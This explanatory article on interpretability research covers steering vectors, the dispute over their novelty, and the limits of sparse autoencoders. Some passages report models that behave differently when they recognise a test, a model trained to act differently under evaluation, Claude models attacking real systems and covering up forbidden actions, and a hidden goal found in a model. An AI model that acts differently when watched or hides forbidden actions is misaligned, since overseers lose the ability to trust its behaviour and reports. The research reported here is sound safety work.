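This does not show that GPT-2-XL has a concept of weddings that lies along that direction, as the team warned in a footnote. The difference between two prompts includes everything that distinguishes them, such as spelling and length, and any part of it might cause the effect. On one prompt, adding only the first 1,120 of the vector's 1,600 numbers produced more wedding words than adding the whole vector. The team had no good explanation for this result, which would be strange if the vector represented one concept and nothing else.

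Steering also doesn't show what the model does when nobody interferes. A vector ten times the size of the residual stream puts the model in a state that probably no text would produce. A failed vector also proves little. In the French example, the model had learned some French, but the vector made from the obvious pair of prompts did not bring it out.

Turner hoped the method could change more than a model's topics and moods. He suspected that it could switch a model's goals on and off, as it had seemed to do in the maze. But he told commenters that it might equally make only superficial changes of style, and that he did not know which.

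### The dispute over prior work

Many readers were enthusiastic. Thomas Kwa called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. But Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who comments as Dan H, asked why posts like this did not discuss related work more thoroughly, and cited *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a paper from December 2022.

Task arithmetic also steers a model by subtraction, but it uses weights rather than activations. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a task, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and add or subtract a multiple of the difference to strengthen or weaken the model's ability at that task. The original post mentioned task arithmetic in only one sentence, in a footnote. Hendrycks asked what it implied about the forum if its readers were so struck by an idea similar to one that academics with no special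 interest in existential risk had already published.

Oliver Habryka, one of the site's developers and moderators, replied that the post cited about ten related works. Hendrycks conceded that he had mistaken a break in the formatting for the end of the related work section. Habryka added that Hendrycks's own papers did not discuss related work in more detail. Another moderator likened posting on LessWrong to submitting a paper to a journal, and said a comment about a missing comparison showed that the review process was working.

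This annoyed a second academic, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt). He wrote that he couldn't tell whether the method was basically task arithmetic, but assumed it was. He said other experts had stopped raising such points on LessWrong because of replies like the one Hendrycks got.

Turner answered that the two methods were very different, since his did not change the weights and needed no fine-tuning. Another commenter added that Turner's method required only a forward pass or two, while task arithmetic needs a lot of training. Hendrycks asked whether the method that needed less computation also performed worse, and the commenter agreed that a direct comparison, for example on reducing toxic text, would be sensible.

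In a longer comment, jsteinhardt said he thought the closest precedents were not in task arithmetic but in computer vision, where researchers had for years changed images by adding vectors to activations. He also doubted that it mattered whether a vector came from subtraction or from training, since simple averaging is much like one step of gradient descent. The comparison holds for a linear probe that starts with all its weights at zero and sees equal numbers of examples of each kind, because its first training step moves the weights along the difference between the average activations. He concluded that the team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use, and that calling them "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead readers. He also called the write-up more thorough than almost anything else on LessWrong. Turner thanked him and said the comment would improve the paper.

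Activation addition is distinct from task arithmetic, though critics suspected the two were the same. The critics were right that the post's language made the method sound newer than it was. Others had already steered language models by adding vectors found through training. The team's advance was to get usable vectors from a pair of prompts in minutes, and they had stated this narrower contribution near the top of the post. Another group independently published a similar method for making models more truthful that same year.

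### What the paper answered

The team released a first version of the paper in August 2023 and later revised and retitled it. The revision addresses the complaint about context. It classifies earlier methods, including task arithmetic, by whether they change weights or activations and by how they obtain their vectors.

Turner and colleagues also compared their method with others. They used a "Love" minus "Hate" vector to make OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, less toxic. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while the best competing method reached 0.122. On Llama 3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Prompting raised OPT's score to 0.200, which suggests that the prompt was poor or that OPT is bad at following instructions, more than that prompting is weak in general.

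They also asked the models to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Their record result, 67% success, came from Llama 3, while the rival methods ran on older models. On OPT, steering succeeded 56% of the time and the best rival method 62% of the time, though its text was much less fluent. The claim to be state of the art on this task therefore depends partly on using a newer model.

Hendrycks and jsteinhardt had also wanted a test against methods that edit weights, but the paper does not contain one. Turner and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out fine-tuning because they wanted to consider lighter interventions. Turner later complained on the forum that people working on activation engineering cited the maze and GPT-2 research too little.

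### Averages, reliability and AxBench

The two prompts in a pair differ in many accidental ways, and averaging over many pairs should cancel some of these differences. A LessWrong post, *Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, tried combining vectors. Turner liked the idea but worried that the combined vector had made the model fixated on one subject. The model began talking about weddings after a prompt about science and superstition.

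Nina Panickssery, Turner and others made averaging standard in 2024 with contrastive activation addition, which they tested on Llama 2 chat models. They wrote many multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as flattery, and paired each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The steering vector is the average difference between the two answers' activations at the answer letter. They added this vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas the original method had changed only the first few positions. The vectors also shifted the models' behaviour in open-ended answers, but large coefficients lowered the quality of the text.

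Other researchers found the method less reliable than its best examples suggest. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs. Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that steering could harm answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used to train the model would. *Steering Clear* (2024), a study of an artificial classification task, found that steering vectors did worse as the task became more complex, for instance when the network packed more features into the same space. Two related methods also gave very uneven results on model families that the original papers hadn't tested.

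In 2023, critics asked for steering vectors to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) observed that no benchmark allowed direct comparisons between these two methods and the many that work on activations, including sparse autoencoders, so they built one, *AxBench*, and ran it on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning.

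The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text. Taking the difference between average activations, as contrastive activation addition does, was among the best methods. Evidently, a direction can be good for detecting a concept even if it is mediocre for steering the model. Wu and colleagues published the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, and released a large collection of such directions with it.

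These results give little reason to use steering just to make a chatbot talk about weddings. Steering is still useful when a prompt can't work, for example because the model would detect it.

### Models that recognise a test

Safety testers have a problem when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Telling the model that the situation is real may only make it more suspicious. In 2025, researchers began using steering vectors to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested.

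To test steering, Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda trained a model to add type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) when it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave them out in real use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. They then made a steering vector from contrasting prompts, using a copy of the model from before this training. Adding the vector made the model behave as if it were in real use, even when the cue was present. Using the earlier copy mattered because testers of a real model would not know in advance what it had learned to do during tests.

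Anthropic used a similar approach that year when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Its researchers suppressed internal directions associated with recognising a test, and suppressing some of them made the model misbehave more often.

That result is harder to interpret than the one with type hints. The vector may have removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested or weakened its caution in general, and either would produce more bad behaviour. Hua and colleagues could check their answer because they had trained the behaviour into their model themselves, but nobody had an independent record of how Sonnet 4.5 would act in the same situations if it believed they were real.

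## Sparse autoencoders, from a toy test to doubts about their use

Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a linear probe or make a steering vector. Many hoped sparse autoencoders would instead list the features a model represents, including ones nobody had thought of.

### Three features in two dimensions

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that small networks can represent more features than they have neurons. The networks do this by giving features overlapping directions rather than a neuron each. The researchers called this *superposition*.

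For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only B is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). Its dot product is 2 with B and −1 with each of the others. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the network reads the features correctly. But if A and B are active, each with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads each of them as only 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel out completely. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

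It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The second number in this example is positive for B, negative for C and zero for A, so it doesn't correspond to any one feature.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It turns an activation x into a list of entries c, then rebuilds x from them:

c = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dc

The columns of D are the dictionary, a set of directions that each have length 1. There are usually many more of them than there are numbers in x. Each entry in c gives the amount of one direction to use. Training adjusts E, b and D to reduce

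loss = |x − x̂|² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the entries, and researchers choose α to set the penalty's strength.

The penalty matters because many dictionaries can rebuild the same data. If the dictionary contains B, the activation (−1, 1.73) needs one entry of size 2. If it contains the directions left, right, up and down, the same activation needs 1 of "left" and 1.73 of "up", a total of 2.73. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty is 2α for the first and 2.73α for the second, so training favours B, the true direction. The directions have a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions.

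### The interim report

Sparse autoencoders are a simple version of sparse coding, an idea that dates from at least 1996. It was still unclear whether they would find a network's real features or just other directions that kept the loss low. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which they tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew.

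They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. To make each artificial activation, they added together about five of these directions with random strengths. They made some features more common than others, and some more likely to appear together. To measure recovery, they matched each true direction f with the most similar dictionary direction d:

recovery = average over every f of (largest f·d)

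Since all the directions have length 1, f·d is the cosine of the angle between them, and a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

With α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely. It still did so with up to eight times as many dictionary directions as features, although larger dictionaries needed a larger α. When α was too small, the autoencoder had low reconstruction error but did not find the true features.

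A real model comes with no list of true features. The team proposed three indirect signs of a good dictionary, which had pointed to roughly the right settings on the artificial data:

- Some entries never activate, because the dictionary has more directions than it needs.
- The loss stays level over a range of values of α.
- Dictionaries of different sizes learn the same directions.

They then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model with 31 million weights, and the signs did not appear as expected. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. Even the largest dictionary had no inactive entries, which suggested that the model represented more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. At that ratio, extracting a large model's features might take more compute than training the model.

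The team called this evidence very weak. In a later comment, Sharkey regretted giving the number because many people had read too much into it. He suspected the autoencoders had needed more training. He had also made the settings harder to find by dividing the penalty by the dictionary size.

### From a tiny model to two papers

In *Minor sparse coding update* (April 2023), the team trained autoencoders on the 64 neurons of one layer in a language model whose residual stream had only 16 dimensions. This time the real and artificial data gave similar results. The team tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to the 9 in dates such as 1945. In a random sample of 31 features, the team marked six as possibly responding to unrelated things, such as the abbreviation "Eqs"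 and parts of words about the brain.

In June, other researchers posted a replication of the artificial-data results on the forum and released their code, since Conjecture's was proprietary. They mentioned two other replications, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

Two papers followed that autumn. Sharkey supervised the first, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR. The team used open models with 70 million and 410 million weights. To measure how understandable a feature was, they had a language model read texts that activated it, write an explanation, and use that explanation to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The SAE's features scored higher on average than neurons or directions found by other methods. They also helped the team locate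 more precisely what a model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

Anthropic's paper, by Bricken and colleagues, appeared a few weeks later. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 directions. A team member rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

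Anthropic's team acknowledged the interim reports and described them as independent work on the same approach. Both groups were responding to Anthropic's earlier research on superposition, and neither simply copied the other. Sharkey guessed that his report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

### Splitting, absorption and misleading scores

Anthropic's team noticed that larger dictionaries split features into several. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one for the letters and one for the digits. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends on the dictionary's size.

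A second problem, absorption, comes from the penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the word is *short*. An accurate dictionary needs two entries, whose strengths total 2. But a single entry halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary whose "starts with S" entry activates for other S-words but not for *short*. Anyone who used that entry to detect words starting with S would miss some of them without knowing why.

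The penalty also makes entries too small. Under Sharkey's comment, a reader gave the example of a single feature with strength 2 and α = 1. The loss for an entry c is (2 − c)² + c, which is lowest at c = 1.5.

Researchers have proposed changes to the method to address all these problems, but it is hard to tell whether a change brings a dictionary closer to the model's real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained transformers and for ones with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) returns to artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.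 The 2022 report had warned that an SAE could reconstruct its data well while recovering the true features poorly, but the artificial data in that report was evidently much easier.

### DeepMind's negative results

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, then tested whether they were useful for a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues posted the findings in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

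The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion weights. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but only asked for something like a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 requests from other sources, including jailbreaks and alarming-looking harmless requests that were not in the training data.

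The team compared ordinary linear probes on the residual stream with probes that could use only a few SAE entries. They expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one that uses all the activations.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 entries could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

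The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much lower these probes' AUROC was than that of probes trained on the original activations.

| | Training requests | Familiar test requests | Unfamiliar test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE with chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on unfamiliar requests suggest that the SAEs discarded information that mattered for the task.

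SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. An entry for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless data contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably improved the linear probes too.

Smith and colleagues said that this experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but that other groups had also found SAEs disappointing. Wu and colleagues, for example, had found in AxBench that prompting was better than SAEs for steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with strong alternatives and found that simpler methods could also detect accidental patterns and poor data. In their companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call the results substantially more negative than those they had reported a few months earlier.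 Their work is not fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan contributed to both. Anthropic researchers who tried to detect misuse of biology, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs.

The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

### Objections to the test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few human-understandable concepts, and a negative result would count against interpretability in general, not SAEs in particular.

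One of the post's authors replied that harmful intent is the sort of thing people want to detect, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and they don't. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The authors had already conceded part of Marks's point in the post, where they said they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat linear probes.

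Another reader pointed out that the labels reflected a human idea of harm. The model might use a slightly different concept, and an SAE that found it accurately would still do worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The reader suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether SAEs reveal a model's own concepts, though it would not make them better at the practical task.

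By the end of the exchange, Marks and the DeepMind researchers largely agreed that SAEs resemble clustering methods, which find useful groupings in data but not necessarily the true ones. Marks said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds considerably. He still thought interpretability could help when researchers have no data that isolates the behaviour they want to remove. For example, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting people's professions from their biographies. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

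### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It proposed that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for such a problem, try simple methods first, and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

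SAEs were their main cautionary example. The team had spent months improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a better score would make possible. They also cited Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had raised the measured rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did not beat the best method, a steering vector from a single pair of prompts.

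Since 2023, critics on the forum had raised doubts about interpretability's practical value. Dan Hendrycks, who had questioned the novelty of Turner's steering work, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course. He said the outcome had been foreseeable and urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture". Another commenter had the opposite worry, arguing that scientific breakthroughs usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Nanda and colleagues agreed that some researchers should work this way, but thought too many already did.

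Four days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argued for continuing. It compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Researchers who know why a safety method works can also better judge whether it will work on future models, which may be very different from today's.

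The post also disputes that ambitious work has made little progress. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of over two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. OpenAI's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are much smaller units than heads, but they had trained new models specifically to have simple circuits. The post concedes that this makes the comparison harder, and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

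A commenter replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because it contains too much detail about the world. He added that if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. He still wanted the research to continue, and Nanda's team had also called reverse-engineering one bet among several. The two sides disagreed mainly about how many researchers should work on it.

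### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, where much of the ambitious programme began, made a similar shift. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that his team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

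Lindsey mostly cited new needs. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can solve harder problems without it. Claude models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why.

One of the team's newer tools is an autoencoder that uses ordinary language in place of a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. Because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, a description can be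 plausible but wrong, so the team checked its findings with other methods. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had also led the 2025 study of SAE probes.

### What sparse autoencoders are still good for

The DeepMind team still recommended SAEs for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues noted that SAEs had helped show that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They also noted that SAEs had helped researchers find a goal that others had deliberately hidden in a model.

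Anthropic still used SAEs this way in 2026. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in the June instalment of *Circuits Updates*, describe how researchers find a worrying conversation, look for the SAE features active in it, and use those features to monitor other conversations. This is laborious because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern only grammar or particular words.

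Researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before giving it to an SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the averaged version concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick out the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. The ordinary features often preserve specific words.

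In late 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire questioned whether neurons had needed untangling. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's findings that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons had a single identifiable role. If this holds for other models, researchers could study many neurons directly, without training an SAE. It is unknown whether it holds for the leading companies' models, because their designs are not public.
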